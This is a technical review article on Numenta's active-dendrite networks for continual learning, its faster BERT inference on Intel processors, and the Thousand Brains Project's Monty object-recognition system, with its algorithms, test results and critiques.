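Ahmad predicted on the podcast that dendrites would be the key to continual learning. A neuron could store a new pattern on one part of a dendrite and leave the rest unchanged. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (Iyer, Grewal and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of this idea in a deep network.

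Each unit in their network receives an ordinary input *x* and a context vector *c*, a list of numbers that indicates the current task. It has several dendrite segments, each with its own weights *u*. The segment with the strongest response to the context, positive or negative, scales the unit's output:

*y* = (*w* · *x* + *b*) × σ(*u* · *c*)

Here *w* and *b* are the unit's ordinary weights and bias, *u* belongs to the selected segment, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layer then applies k-winners to the scaled outputs.

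Suppose a unit's ordinary sum is 4. In one task its strongest segment responds with 2, so the unit outputs 4 × 0.88 = 3.5 and has a good chance of winning. In another task the strongest response is −3, so the output falls to 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and other units will probably win.

Each task therefore tends to use its own set of units. Backpropagation changes only the weights of the winning units and their selected segments, which leaves intact most of what the network learned for other tasks. These segments scale a unit's activation and learn from the network's overall error, whereas segments in the original HTM neuron prepared a cell to fire and learned by a local Hebbian rule.

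### Results on robot tasks and scrambled digits

In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm has to learn several tasks. Iyer and colleagues used 10 of them, such as opening a drawer or pushing a button, and mixed them together during training. They compared their network with a standard one that had slightly more weights. Both networks received the task's identity, which the standard one took as an extra input.

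| Task | Success with active dendrites | Success of standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| Open a drawer | 99.7% | 86.0% |
| Insert a peg | 71.7% | 47.0% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 47.7% | 17.3% |
| Average of all 10 tasks | 87.5% | 76.6% |

A larger standard network did no better, averaging 73.1%. Results varied widely between training runs, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared only the best runs of each network (95.6% against 88.2%).

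The second test, permuted MNIST, measures forgetting. Each task scrambles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed way, and the network learns the tasks one after another without returning to earlier ones. During training, Iyer and colleagues gave the network the average of each task's training images as context. During testing, the network received no task label, so the stored average closest to the new image served as the context.

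| Version | Accuracy after 10 tasks | Accuracy after 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No task labels during training | 94.3% | 76.9% |
| Task labels during training | 94.6% | 81.4% |
| Task labels, plus synaptic intelligence | 97.2% | 91.6% |

Iyer and colleagues say their network can exceed 90% accuracy on 100 tasks, but only with synaptic intelligence, an earlier method that slows changes to the weights that mattered most for previous tasks. Ordinary networks, including a 10-layer one with 35 million weights, did worse than the one with dendrites. A dendritic network limited to the same number of weights still reached 78.5% on 100 tasks.

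### Did the task signal do the work?

In the Meta-World test, the standard network received the same task signal as the network with active dendrites and still did worse. This is some evidence that the benefit didn't come only from the task signal, which might reduce forgetting in almost any network. But the standard network also lacked sparse weights and k-winners, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dendrites.

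The results give little support to the idea that a unit needs many dendrite segments. According to the appendix of *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a version with one segment per unit succeeded in 85.6% of the Meta-World tests, compared with 87.5% for ten segments and 89% for twenty. A single segment has one weight for each of the 10 tasks, so it only stores how strongly the unit should respond in each task.

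Iyer and colleagues make a similar point about permuted MNIST in the appendix. After training, each task multiplies a unit's output by a fixed number, so a table of these numbers could replace the dendrites. With 100 tasks, this would shrink the network from 324 million weights to 3.4 million. They kept the dendrites so that the design could later handle a context that changes from one input to the next, but neither test required this.

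Permuted MNIST also makes the task unusually easy to infer. Each task moves the dark and light areas to different places, so the average images look quite different. A robot doing two jobs in the same kitchen would get no such clue from what it sees. The version trained without task labels also kept earlier training images in memory, though it used them only to identify the task. The ordinary networks in this test received only the current image, so Iyer and colleagues didn't measure how much a task signal alone would have helped those networks.

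But the signal was not enough by itself. The network did much better with both dendrites and sparse activity than with either alone, and its accuracy dropped sharply when more units were active. Adding segments improved accuracy only slightly.

Nicolas Masse, Gregory Grant and David Freedman introduced an earlier, simpler method, context-dependent gating, in 2018. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) explains that this method uses an outside signal to activate a different, partly overlapping set of units for each task. The sets are chosen in advance. On many tasks, the network with dendrites beat this method, but it did slightly worse when both used synaptic intelligence. Masse's method has the advantage of receiving the correct task label during testing. Still, the close result suggests that the main benefit comes from giving each task its own set of units,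 and that the network doesn't have to learn which ones.

More recent work suggests that the learning rule matters too. *Unipolar Neuron Networks Trained by Recirculation for Reward-Based Continual Learning* (2026) describes a network in which a task code switches dendritic branches on and off. Even with this code, the network forgot earlier tasks when trained with gradients, as in backpropagation, but it forgot very little when trained with recirculation, an alternative learning method. Numenta's network retained earlier tasks with backpropagation, so a task signal can work with gradients, but whether it does seems to depend on the rest of the design.

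### Faster language models on ordinary processors

Numenta's commercial work focused on speed. In January 2023, the company reported results for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and businesses use for tasks such as classifying text. Numenta's version, running on Intel's new Xeon processors, handled 62 times as much text per second as BERT did on the previous generation of Xeons. The new processors had added circuits for multiplying matrices, so the gain didn't come from Numenta's methods alone.

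Intel's *Numenta Delivers Powerful Inference Performance* compares the larger version of BERT on two of these processors with an Nvidia A100, a graphics chip from 2020. Numenta's version was 35 times faster when the graphics chip handled one short text at a time. Graphics chips are more efficient when they process many texts together, and the advantage fell to nine times when the A100 handled eight at once. The test compared Numenta's optimised model with a standard one, so it doesn't show that the Intel processor is the faster chip. Intel gives a figure of 17 times for a later generation of Xeons. It also reports a 20-fold gain on long documents, using processors with especially fast memory.

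NuPIC, the product that followed, runs on the customer's own processors, which keeps the customer's data private. Tryolabs (2023), a contractor that helped build NuPIC, describes one part that runs models on ordinary processors and another that adapts them to a customer's data. The second part still needed graphics chips. The first version came with BERT models, and Numenta added text-generating models in version 2.0. The published tests of how fast the models run provide no evidence about active dendrites or continual learning.

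### Did others adopt these methods?

Sparsity has become common in large language models, but mostly in a different form from Numenta's. Many leading models divide some of their layers into blocks called experts and use only a few for each piece of text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time. Choosing the highest-scoring experts resembles k-winners, but selects whole blocks instead of single units. Each block is dense, so it suits existing graphics chips. This approach, called mixture of experts, did not come from Numenta. Researchers proposed it in 1991.

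Some companies are building hardware for sparse computing. One is Sparxity, a German company that sells racks of chips designed to skip unnecessary work in AI models (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems*). Peddie reports 30 customers and 70,000 chips built. The company's chip, SpiNNaker2, comes from research separate from Numenta's.

Recent projects use dendrites in very different ways. *Neuromorphic Online Clustering and Its Application to Spike Sorting* (2025) uses them to work out which neuron produced each pulse in a brain recording. *Dendritic Resonate-and-Fire Neuron for Effective and Efficient Long Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that increasing the number of dendrites per neuron from one to 16 raised accuracy from 80.3% to 85.1% on images presented as sequences. The network in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*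 (2026) uses context to rescale a layer's inputs, whereas Numenta's rescales each unit's output. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) compares a branching network with standard networks with the same number of weights.

Like Numenta's work, these projects draw on dendrites, but each has its own design. Numenta's full combination of sparse weights, k-winners and active dendrites has not become standard in deep learning.

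## How does Monty learn and recognise objects?

Monty applies the theory of columns to three-dimensional objects in a simulated world. It moves a small sensor over an object and stores what it finds at each location, using coordinates fixed to the object. To recognise the object later, it looks for the stored object, orientation and location that best explain the readings from the moving sensor. *Thousand-Brains Systems* sets out the mathematics.

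### Modules and messages

Monty has three kinds of component. Sensor modules turn raw data into a standard message. Learning modules, the counterparts of cortical columns, store models of objects and test hypotheses against them. The motor system moves the sensors.

These components share a message format called the Cortical Messaging Protocol. Every message contains a pose (a location and an orientation) and can also contain features such as colour. All poses use the same coordinate system, for example one centred on the body.

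In the published tests, the sensor is a simulated camera that measures colour and depth in a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, zoomed in on a small part of the object. The sensor module reduces the patch to a description of the point at its centre: where the point is, which way the surface faces, the directions in which it curves most and least, how strongly it curves, and its colour. The learning module receives this description, not the picture. A touch sensor could send a message of the same form, so a learning module can work the same way whichever sense its input comes from. A learning module can also take input from another learning module.

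### Storing an object

To learn an object, Monty stores each observation as a triple of location, local orientation and features. One triple for a mug might record a point 4 cm to the right of the mug's centre and 5 cm above its base, where the surface faces right and is red. For each new message, the learning module goes through these steps:

1. It subtracts the sensor's previous location from its current one to get the movement.
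2. It rotates the movement to undo the object's tilt, then adds the result to its previous location on the object. This is path integration, with the first location chosen arbitrarily.
3. It rotates the sensed surface orientation in the same way.
4. It stores the triple, unless the model already contains a very similar one nearby.

Monty needs to make each observation only once, and adding a new triple doesn't change the old ones. *Thousand-Brains Systems* calls this the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning. The comparison is loose, because the program adds an entry to a list instead of gradually strengthening a connection. A reply in the forum thread *How learning in monty works (algorithmically)?* uses the more cautious term "Hebbian-like" and adds that the project also has object models that account for how often a feature occurs at a location.

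The second and third steps require the object's orientation. In the published tests, the researchers supplied the object's name and true orientation during learning. In most tests, they showed Monty each object in 14 orientations, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. Monty could use the supplied orientations to combine all 14 views into one model without working out how they fitted together.

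Monty can also learn without these labels. It first tries to recognise the object, and if no stored model fits, it starts a new one. *Thousand-Brains Systems* doesn't test this mode, so its results show how well Monty recognises objects after learning them with labels for their identity and orientation.

### Hypotheses from a single observation

A hypothesis in Monty consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. At the start, every stored point on every known object is a possible location. Monty calculates the rotation for each one directly from the first observation:

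*R*(object) = *R*(sensed) × *R*(stored)⁻¹

Here *R*(sensed) is the orientation of the surface under the sensor, *R*(stored) is the orientation stored at that point in the model, and the exponent −1 means the reverse rotation. Suppose Monty learned a mug standing upright and now senses a surface that faces straight up. The mug must have turned 90 degrees anticlockwise if the sensor is on what was the right wall, or clockwise if the sensor is on what was the left wall.

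Unlike Numenta's earlier simulations, Monty can recognise an object at an angle it has never seen, because it calculates rotations instead of choosing from a fixed list.

In three dimensions, an object could still spin around the direction its surface faces, so Monty also uses the direction in which the surface curves most to work out the object's rotation. A line of curvature looks the same from either end, so each point usually produces two possible rotations, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Evidence Based Learning Module*. A flat or spherical surface has no direction of greatest curvature, so Monty samples several rotations there. For an object with 1,000 stored points, Monty would start with at least 2,000 hypotheses.

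### How movement changes the scores

When the sensor moves, Monty updates the location in every hypothesis:

*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *R*(object)⁻¹ × *v*

Here *v* is the movement relative to the body. If the sensor moves 3 cm to the right across the fallen mug, the right-wall hypothesis predicts that it has moved 3 cm towards the base, while the left-wall hypothesis predicts 3 cm towards the rim. The next observation can show which is correct.

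Monty compares that observation with the stored points near each new location. The search area is almost a sphere where the surface curves strongly and flatter where it doesn't, so that Monty looks further along the surface than away from it. If several stored points lie within the area, only the best match counts. The score then changes as follows:

| Comparison | Change in evidence |
|---|---|
| No stored point is near the predicted location | −1 |
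| Surface orientation | From −1 (opposite) to +1 (perfect match) |
| Colour and other features | From 0 (no match) to +1 (perfect match) |

Monty can therefore count a wrong surface orientation against a hypothesis, but not a wrong colour. The developers chose this rule so that Monty would still recognise a blue mug after learning a red one. The Thousand Brains Project admits that the rule only partly achieves this, because Monty compares hypotheses with one another. If Monty has also learned a blue soup can, sensing the blue mug adds colour evidence for the can and none for the mug.

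The Thousand Brains Project's *Learning Module* explains that Monty keeps a running score for each hypothesis so that later observations can make up for a faulty one. Two earlier versions permanently rejected a hypothesis after one inconsistent observation, much as each touch removed candidates in the example of a finger on a cup. A single faulty reading could therefore rule out the correct answer.

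With this change, Monty lost the ability to recognise an object at a different size. The oldest version could do this by matching movements between points, but it worked only if the sensor repeated movements stored in the model. The current version has no way to handle differences in size, which is also one of the least developed parts of the Thousand Brains Theory.

By default, scores add up without limit and old evidence never loses weight. That suits tests in which Monty examines one isolated object at a time. But if the sensor moved from a mug to a plate, Monty could recognise the plate only after the new evidence outweighed the evidence for the mug.

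### When Monty stops

Monty stops when its best hypothesis scores far enough above the others. *Thousand-Brains Systems* defines the required lead as a fixed number of points, while the project's documentation defines it as a percentage of the highest score. With a setting of 20% and a top score of 10, Monty continues as long as any other hypothesis scores more than 8. If no hypothesis for any object has a positive score, Monty classifies the object as new. In the published tests, it also stopped after a maximum number of steps, such as 500, and returned its best hypothesis.

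A plain cylinder would never meet the first condition, because turning it around its axis changes nothing that a sensor could detect. Monty therefore reports that the leading rotations are equivalent if all the leading hypotheses concern the same object and the set of leading rotations has hardly changed for about five steps.

This rule lets Monty discover symmetry without a label, but Monty could also mistake a mug for a symmetrical object if the sensor didn't reach the handle soon enough. The tests' scoring made such mistakes easy to miss. When Monty reported several rotations, the researchers measured its error from the rotation closest to the truth, so reporting more rotations could only lower the error. To check for such mistakes, they turned the stored models to the reported rotations, measured how closely the shapes coincided, and found that most were nearly indistinguishable.

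### Finding the handle

Monty can explore in two ways that don't depend on its models. An eye-like sensor pivots at random from a fixed position and reverses its last movement if it slips off the object. A finger-like sensor follows the surface and tends to trace strong curves, such as a rim or a handle. Both can waste time on places that fit all the leading hypotheses equally well, and the eye-like sensor can't see the far side of the object.

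A learning module can instead use its models to choose the next place to look. Suppose that Monty is sensing a red mug with its handle on the right. It knows a mug and a soup can, both 8 cm wide and similar in colour. The invented scores below follow three of its many hypotheses, with the latest change in brackets:

| Observation | Mug, handle on right | Mug, handle on left | Soup can |
|---|---|---|---|
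| 1. Curved red wall | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2. Curved red wall, 2 cm higher | 2.8 (+1.9) | 2.7 (+1.8) | 2.4 (+1.7) |
| 3. Red handle, after a chosen move | 4.6 (+1.8) | 1.7 (−1) | 1.4 (−1) |

The first observation adds evidence only for colour and curvature strength, because Monty uses the surface orientation to calculate the rotations. After the second observation, with a 20% setting, Monty keeps every hypothesis with evidence above 2.24, so all three remain.

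The learning module now compares its best hypothesis, the mug with its handle on the right, with its best hypothesis for a different object, the can. It rotates each model as its hypothesis requires and lines the two up at the sensor's supposed location. For each point on the mug, it measures the distance to the nearest point on the can. The front walls almost coincide, but the tip of the handle is 3 cm from the can, further than any other point on the mug. The module then sends the motor system a goal state, here a position from which the sensor would see the handle.

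When the sensor reaches the handle, the other two hypotheses each lose a point because their models have nothing at that location. The cut-off rises to 3.68, leaving one hypothesis, and Monty reports a mug with its handle on the right. Monty can use the same method to distinguish between two orientations of one object.

Finding no handle would be less informative. If the object were a can, the sensor would detect the wall behind where a handle would be. A mug has a wall there too, so the mug hypothesis might lose no evidence, because Monty scores the surfaces it senses and has no separate penalty for an expected surface that is missing. People do notice such absences, for example when they step onto a stair that isn't there.

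In the simulation, the sensor jumps to the chosen position. A physical robot would have to plan a path there that avoids collisions. When several learning modules propose moves, the motor system follows the module whose best hypothesis has the highest score per observation.

### Voting with locations

As in the theory, several learning modules can recognise an object in fewer steps by voting. Each module sends the others its stronger hypotheses after adjusting their locations for the distance between the sensors:

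*x*(vote) = *x*(sender) + *R*(object)⁻¹ × *d*

Here *d* is the step from the sender's sensor to the receiver's. Suppose one sensor is on the left wall of the mug and another is on the tip of the handle, 11 cm to the right. The first module's hypothesis that the object is a mug predicts that the second sensor is on the handle, which matches what the second module has found. Its hypothesis that the object is a can puts the second sensor in empty space, 3 cm beyond the can's right wall, so the vote for the can supports none of the second module's hypotheses.

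Monty's votes therefore depend on how an object's parts are arranged, unlike the votes in the 2017 theory. The sensors can also move independently, because the modules recalculate *d* at each step.

Before voting, each module rescales its scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. If the scores range from −4 to 6, a score of 5 becomes 0.8. For each of its own hypotheses, the receiving module averages the nearby votes, giving closer ones more weight, and adds the result to that hypothesis's score. Rescaling prevents a module that has made many observations from dominating the rest, but it also means that a module with very little evidence still casts a vote of 1 for its highest-scoring hypothesis.

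The calculation works only if the modules use matching coordinates for the object. The Thousand Brains Project's *Reference Frame Transforms* says Monty assumes this because the modules learned the object at the same time. If they learned it separately, one module's coordinates for the mug could be rotated or shifted relative to another's, and Monty would need to store a correction.

The project's pages aren't fully consistent about what a vote contains. The Thousand Brains Project's undated page *Use Pose for Voting* says that modules don't yet send hypotheses about pose. In the published algorithm, the sender uses its hypothesised rotation to adjust each location, but the receiver compares only locations, which may be what the page means. The team is still discussing the design. In a recorded meeting, *Review of Reference Frame Transforms in Monty* (2025), they talked about problems with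 sharing locations and considered having modules vote on the position of the object's centre instead.

### A robot's method for finding itself on a map

Monty's recognition algorithm closely resembles a particle filter, which robots use to find their position on a map. The robot starts with many guesses about its position, called particles. As it moves, it shifts every guess to match its movement and gives more weight to those that predict its sensor readings well. Monty does the same with many small maps, one for each object, so it has to work out both which map it is on and where it is on that map.

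*Thousand-Brains Systems* acknowledges this likeness and credits Pezzementi and colleagues (2011) and Browatzki and colleagues (2014) with treating object recognition as a problem of finding one's location. Browatzki's team had already used a particle filter to recognise three-dimensional objects. Their system located a camera on an imaginary sphere around the object and compared large images, whereas Monty locates a small patch on the object itself. The team used a single system with no voting and didn't measure how accurately it estimated an object's orientation.

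Monty calculates its hypotheses from the first observation and, as documented, keeps the same set throughout. A standard particle filter, by contrast, often starts with random hypotheses and repeatedly replaces weak ones with slightly altered copies of strong ones. Monty's approach avoids a long search through possible rotations, but it makes the first observation unusually important. If that reading of the surface is wrong by 10 degrees, the rotations calculated from it will be too, and a 10 cm movement would then put even the best hypothesis about 1.7 cm from its true location. The search area can allow for small errors of this kind, and Monty may do better with a hypothesis that started from a neighbouring point.

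The core of the algorithm isn't new. Monty's contribution is to combine it with small sensors, models learned through movement, movements chosen using those models, and voting. The published algorithm doesn't deal with abstract ideas, although Hawkins extends the theory to them.

### What comes from the brain theory?

A reply in the forum thread *Cortical column I/O vs. Monty's message handling* says that a learning module corresponds roughly to one whole cortical column, though it lacks some of a column's features. The general plan follows the theory, but the mechanisms are mostly engineering:

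| Function | Brain theory | Monty |
|---|---|---|
| Location on the object | Cells like grid cells in layer 6 | Three numbers, for height, width and depth |
| Movement | A copy of the movement command | The difference between two body-centred locations |
| Correction for rotation | The thalamus rotates incoming signals | The learning module applies a different rotation for each hypothesis |
| Several possible locations | Many cells active together | A list with a separate score for each |
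| Voting | Object identity | Object identity and location |

Monty doesn't simulate neurons, which Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins describe as a deliberate choice. It uses explicit three-dimensional models of objects, which the project's developers say are easier to inspect and debug. The developers say they don't think the brain stores objects this way, and they might later replace the models with something closer to HTM and grid cells. They could do this without rebuilding the rest of Monty, because other components depend only on a module's messages.

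Some of the differences may not matter. The Thousand Brains Project's *Can we change the CMP to use displacements instead of locations?* says there is reasonable evidence that the brain uses movements directly, but the team has found no clear practical benefit in copying this. Monty's design also allows for other sources of movement information, and the project's *Other Aspects* lists copies of motor commands, the apparent motion of a scene and the body's sense of its own position.

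The list of hypotheses is a more serious departure from the brain theory, because it avoids two problems that the theory hasn't solved. A computer can store thousands of possible locations without their collapsing into one, as they tend to in models of grid cells. Monty can also test a different rotation for each hypothesis at the same time. The proposed switching in the thalamus would give a column its signals in only one rotation at a time, so the column would have to test possible rotations one after another or narrow them down some other way.

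## What has Monty achieved in tests, and what remains untested?

In a simulator, Monty accurately recognises single household objects, even at angles it has never seen, and learns them from little data. *Thousand-Brains Systems* reports the first measurements of Monty's performance, including a comparison with a standard deep network. The team has also tried Monty with real cameras, a robot and an ultrasound probe, and has started work on objects made of other objects. These demonstrations are much weaker evidence of how well Monty works.

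### Recognising 77 household objects

The tests used the YCB set, a collection of 77 household objects such as mugs, food cans and cutlery. The researchers placed each object on its own in Habitat, a simulator. Monty learned every object from 14 angles, then had to identify each one and its orientation.

In the easiest test, the objects appeared at angles Monty had learned, but its sensor took a different path over them and so sensed different points. Other tests added noise, random new orientations, or both. In the hardest test, the researchers also replaced every colour reading with the same intense blue.

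| Test | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned orientations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Learned orientations, with noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New orientations, with noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New orientations, with noise, all surfaces blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Random guessing would score 1.3%. The result for new orientations is the most impressive, because Monty's score fell by less than six points.

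The noise shifted each sensed location at random, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and tilted the sensed surface directions by about 2 degrees. It also distorted colour and curvature. Monty was trained without noise, so its small loss of accuracy is a good sign. But random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, while a real depth camera can produce the same error across a whole shiny surface.

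The researchers take Monty's 73.1% accuracy in the blue test as evidence that it relies on shape. Monty clearly does rely mostly on shape, but its accuracy still fell by 15 percentage points when the colours changed. Its scoring rule probably explains much of the drop, since a blue reading adds evidence for any object that really is blue.

A smaller test also suggests that Monty relies on shape. The researchers compared the evidence Monty collected for ten objects and found that the objects fell into groups of cutlery, boxes and cups. A yellow cup ended up far from a mostly yellow sugar box.

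### Do better movements and more sensors help?

The next tests used noise and five new orientations per object. Monty reached a confident answer more often, and in fewer steps, with a finger-like sensor that followed strong curves than with an eye-like sensor that moved at random. The finger-like sensor could also reach the far side of the object, so following curves may account for only part of the gain.

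Letting Monty choose moves that test its leading hypotheses improved its results only slightly. Accuracy rose from 95.6% to 96.4%, and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. The test had 385 trials (77 objects in five orientations), so the gain in accuracy was three more correct answers.

The researchers expect such moves to matter more when objects are harder to tell apart. In one example, Monty had felt only the handle of a spoon, which could also have belonged to a fork. It jumped to the other end, and the evidence quickly shifted to the spoon. The example shows that the method can work as intended, but Monty rarely needed it to tell the 77 objects apart.

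To test voting, the researchers gave Monty a grid of eye-like sensors that moved together, each with its own learning module. Monty stopped when two modules had reached an answer. Adding modules greatly reduced the number of steps Monty needed and left accuracy about the same.

Voting may not explain all of this improvement, because adding modules makes it more likely that two of them will finish early, even if they never communicate. The paper reports no test of the same grids with voting switched off. Fewer steps also don't necessarily mean less computing, because every module does its own calculations at each step.

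### Learning from a few views

The researchers compared Monty with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and processes them with the same kind of architecture as a language model. One version had already been trained on 14 million photographs, and the team fine-tuned it on the YCB objects. They trained two others from scratch, one with 75 passes through the YCB pictures and the other with a single pass, as Monty had.

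Each picture showed a whole object in colour and depth. To make the test more equal, the researchers fixed Monty's sensor in one place, so that it saw only one side of the object at a time. They also turned off Monty's hypothesis-testing moves and removed the noise.

The transformer had to learn both tasks together, so the researchers trained it to reduce a combined error:

*L* = *L*(object) + λ × *L*(rotation)

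Here λ sets the importance of getting the rotation right. Raising or lowering it improved one task at the expense of the other, and the researchers settled on 1. They also tuned the learning rate and the length of training.

After one view of each object, Monty named about 50% of objects correctly at new orientations, compared with about 30% for the transformer trained from scratch for 75 rounds. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. The transformer version that saw each picture once never did much better than chance. Only the pretrained transformer learned to name objects from as few views as Monty, but it remained poor at estimating their orientation.

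Monty's orientation estimates were less reliable in this test. After eight views, its average error was 46 degrees, even though the researchers counted only objects it had named correctly. The medians in the first table can hide large errors. For example, if a quarter of the estimates were upside down and the rest perfect, the average error would be 45 degrees and the median would be zero.

Several features of the comparison favoured Monty on orientation:

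- Monty's software calculates surface directions from depth and applies the geometry of rotation, which its engineers built in. The pretrained transformer had learned from colour photographs alone, so it had to learn to use depth from at most 1,078 pictures.
- Monty can report several orientations for a symmetrical object, and the researchers scored the closest one. They describe no such allowance for the transformer, which had to give a single orientation even for a plain can.
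- The researchers did not let the transformer train on altered copies of its pictures, a routine technique called data augmentation. They wanted both systems to have the same data. But a developer can turn a picture by 30 degrees to get a new example with a known orientation at almost no cost.

*Thousand-Brains Systems* doesn't test Monty against PoseCNN or DenseFusion, two deep networks designed to estimate the orientation of objects. That would have been a harder test, and how Monty would rank against such specialist systems is unknown. The paper does cite both networks, and points out that they need full models of the objects during training to handle symmetry, whereas Monty detects symmetry without being given them. The team had considered a wider comparison, and a forum post by the Thousand Brains Project (2024) describes a review of leading vision systems that it might include in a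 coming paper.

The results support the researchers' main argument, that a system with a built-in way to represent three-dimensional structure needs fewer examples. But an engineer could build in the same geometry without the cortical theory, so the results don't show that the theory is the best source for such a system.

### Learning one object at a time

To test continual learning, the researchers taught each system the 77 objects in sequence, without returning to earlier ones. After each new object, they tested the system on all the objects it had been taught so far. Monty's accuracy declined only slightly, as similar objects became easier to confuse. The pretrained transformer forgot earlier objects almost as soon as it learned new ones.

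This test was unusually hard for a transformer, because when every training picture shows the same object, the network can reduce its error by always giving that object's name. The researchers stopped training on each object at 90% accuracy because training further made the forgetting worse. They say they couldn't use a common remedy that ignores the outputs for earlier objects, because with only one output left, the network would always be right and would have nothing to learn.

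*Thousand-Brains Systems* defends the test on the grounds that animals often meet one kind of thing at a time. That is a good reason to want a system that can learn this way, but a developer who needed one would not train a transformer as the test does. The usual way to prevent forgetting is to mix old pictures in with the new. Another is to freeze the pretrained network and store a typical pattern of its activity for each object, so that adding an object doesn't change the patterns stored for the others. The paper does not compare Monty with either method.

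Monty avoids forgetting much as the second of these methods does, by storing each object separately. Its memory therefore grows with every object. The researchers anticipate the objection that this is an unfair advantage, and reply that Monty held about 4 million values after learning all 77 objects, while the transformer had about 86 million. They also cite a 2021 model by Leadholm and colleagues that used reference frames and Hebbian learning, and resisted forgetting with a fixed amount of memory.

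The reply shows that Monty didn't succeed here by having more memory than the transformer, but the growth of its memory remains a concern. Monty stored about 52,000 values per object. At that rate, it would need as much memory as the transformer after roughly 1,650 objects, while the transformer was pretrained on more than 21,000 categories.

### How much computing did each need?

According to *Thousand-Brains Systems*, training the pretrained transformer took about 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty. The paper misprints the figure for the transformer trained from scratch as "34,0000", but readers can work out the right number from the paper's method.

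The researchers assumed that training on one picture takes three times as much computation as recognising it, so the total training computation is proportional to the number of pictures times the number of rounds. Pretraining used 14 million pictures for 90 rounds, or 1.26 billion picture views. Training from scratch used 1,078 pictures for 75 rounds, or 80,850 views, about 15,600 times fewer. Dividing 528 million by 15,600 gives about 34,000.

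The same calculation gives the cost of fine-tuning alone, which the paper doesn't report separately:

| Training of the transformer | Picture views | Operations compared with Monty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 1.26 billion | 528 million times as many |
| From scratch | 80,850 | About 34,000 times as many |
| Fine-tuning alone | 26,950 | About 11,000 times as many |

The largest figure is relevant to how much computation it takes to learn from scratch. A developer who downloads a pretrained network only has to fine-tune it, and the original training also benefits other users. Even if only fine-tuning is counted, the network needs about 11,000 times as much computation as Monty, and none of the objections to the comparison would erase Monty's advantage. The saving in time or electricity could be smaller, because graphics chips are very efficient at the regular calculations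 that transformers use.

Monty's advantage is smaller when recognising objects, since it has to test hypotheses about every object it has learned. It was still more accurate than the transformers for a given amount of computation, especially when it could move around the object. But the computation needed rises in proportion to the number of objects. With 7,700 objects instead of 77, each recognition would take about 100 times as many operations, whereas a transformer would mainly need a larger final layer. The researchers hope to limit this growth by merging models and letting objects share parts.

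The Thousand Brains Project's publicity claimed more than the paper did. Its *Major Milestone Alert* announced that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". *Thousand-Brains Systems* says that its main purpose is not to show that Monty is better than all other learning systems, and the pretrained transformer matched Monty at naming objects from few views.

### Composite, moving and multiple objects

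The published tests all used single objects that stayed still. They didn't cover learning without labels, objects with parts that move, or actions that change the world. Of the abilities still missing, the team has worked most visibly on composite objects, such as a mug with a logo.

The Thousand Brains Project's *Make Dataset to Test Compositional Objects* describes a test in which Monty learns a mug and a logo separately, then has to recognise them together. Some logos may bend halfway along, to test whether Monty can link two objects one location at a time, as the 2025 theory proposes. The team has built a first set of composite objects and runs Monty on it as a regular benchmark.

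Learning the parts separately makes the task easier. A child may never see a bird's wing on its own, yet learns that it is part of the bird. The team eventually wants Monty to find such parts without help. The team also plans a dinner-table test with modern or medieval plates and cutlery, in their usual places or lined up in a row. Monty would have to recognise the setting from the arrangement of familiar objects, and later rearrange them.

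The team also has to decide how to measure success when nobody labels an object's parts. The Thousand Brains Project's *Exploring Benchmarks for Hierarchical Learning and Compositional Object Models* (2025) discusses prediction error as one option. This is the difference between what Monty expects to sense next and what it senses. Measuring it requires no labels, but a system could predict surfaces well without dividing an object into sensible parts.

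When several objects are in view, Monty has to notice that its sensor has moved from one to another. The original scoring makes this slow, because old evidence never loses weight. At a team retreat in September 2025, members presented scores based on an exponential moving average, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Brighton Retreat Final Presentations* (2025). In its usual form, such an average works like this:

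score(new) = (1 − *a*) × score(old) + *a* × latest evidence

If *a* is 0.1, an old score keeps about 12% of its weight after 20 observations, so evidence from a plate would soon outweigh earlier evidence from a mug. A larger *a* would let Monty switch faster but make it more sensitive to a few bad readings. A forum member who watched the presentations supported a suggestion to use several rates at once.

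Work on moving objects was at an earlier stage. The Thousand Brains Project held a meeting in November 2025 on how cortical columns might learn behaviour and causality, which suggests that it was still working out the theory.

### Real cameras, robots and ultrasound

Monty's first demonstration outside the simulator used an iPad, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Project Showcase*. The iPad's camera takes an image of an object, and Monty moves a small patch across the image. A reply in the forum thread *A chat about vision systems* explains that the camera is fixed and the image is static. The demonstration therefore tested Monty on real sensor data but not on real movement.

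The Thousand Brains Project's *Robot Hackathon Presentations and Results* describes a LEGO robot from a team hackathon in May 2025 as the first case of Monty actively moving its sensors in the physical world. The robot won first place for its "outstanding success rate", although a hackathon is not a controlled test. Another team used the front camera of a small drone to sense scenes from the air.

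A third team attached a tracker to an ultrasound probe so that Monty would have data on the probe's movement, even when a person was holding it. Monty could then combine the scans into a model of the object, as it does with camera readings. The Thousand Brains Project's *Ultrasound Perception with Monty* provides code and data for repeating the work, including scans of a coffee mug, a spam can and a rubber heart. The code tests Monty on scans not used in training.

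Ultrasound suits Monty well, because each scan shows only a small part of the object and its meaning depends on where the probe is. The project hopes to help people in places with few medical resources use ultrasound. Recognising household objects is an early step towards medical use. A mug keeps its shape, but a patient breathes, organs move and soft tissue gives way under the probe. Monty would also need to handle differences in size and shape between patients, and the version in the published tests can't recognise even a rigid object at a new size.

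### What happened to the goals for 2026?

In December 2025 Hawkins presented the project's aims for the coming year. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) lists them as expanding the community, building a platform and adding capabilities.

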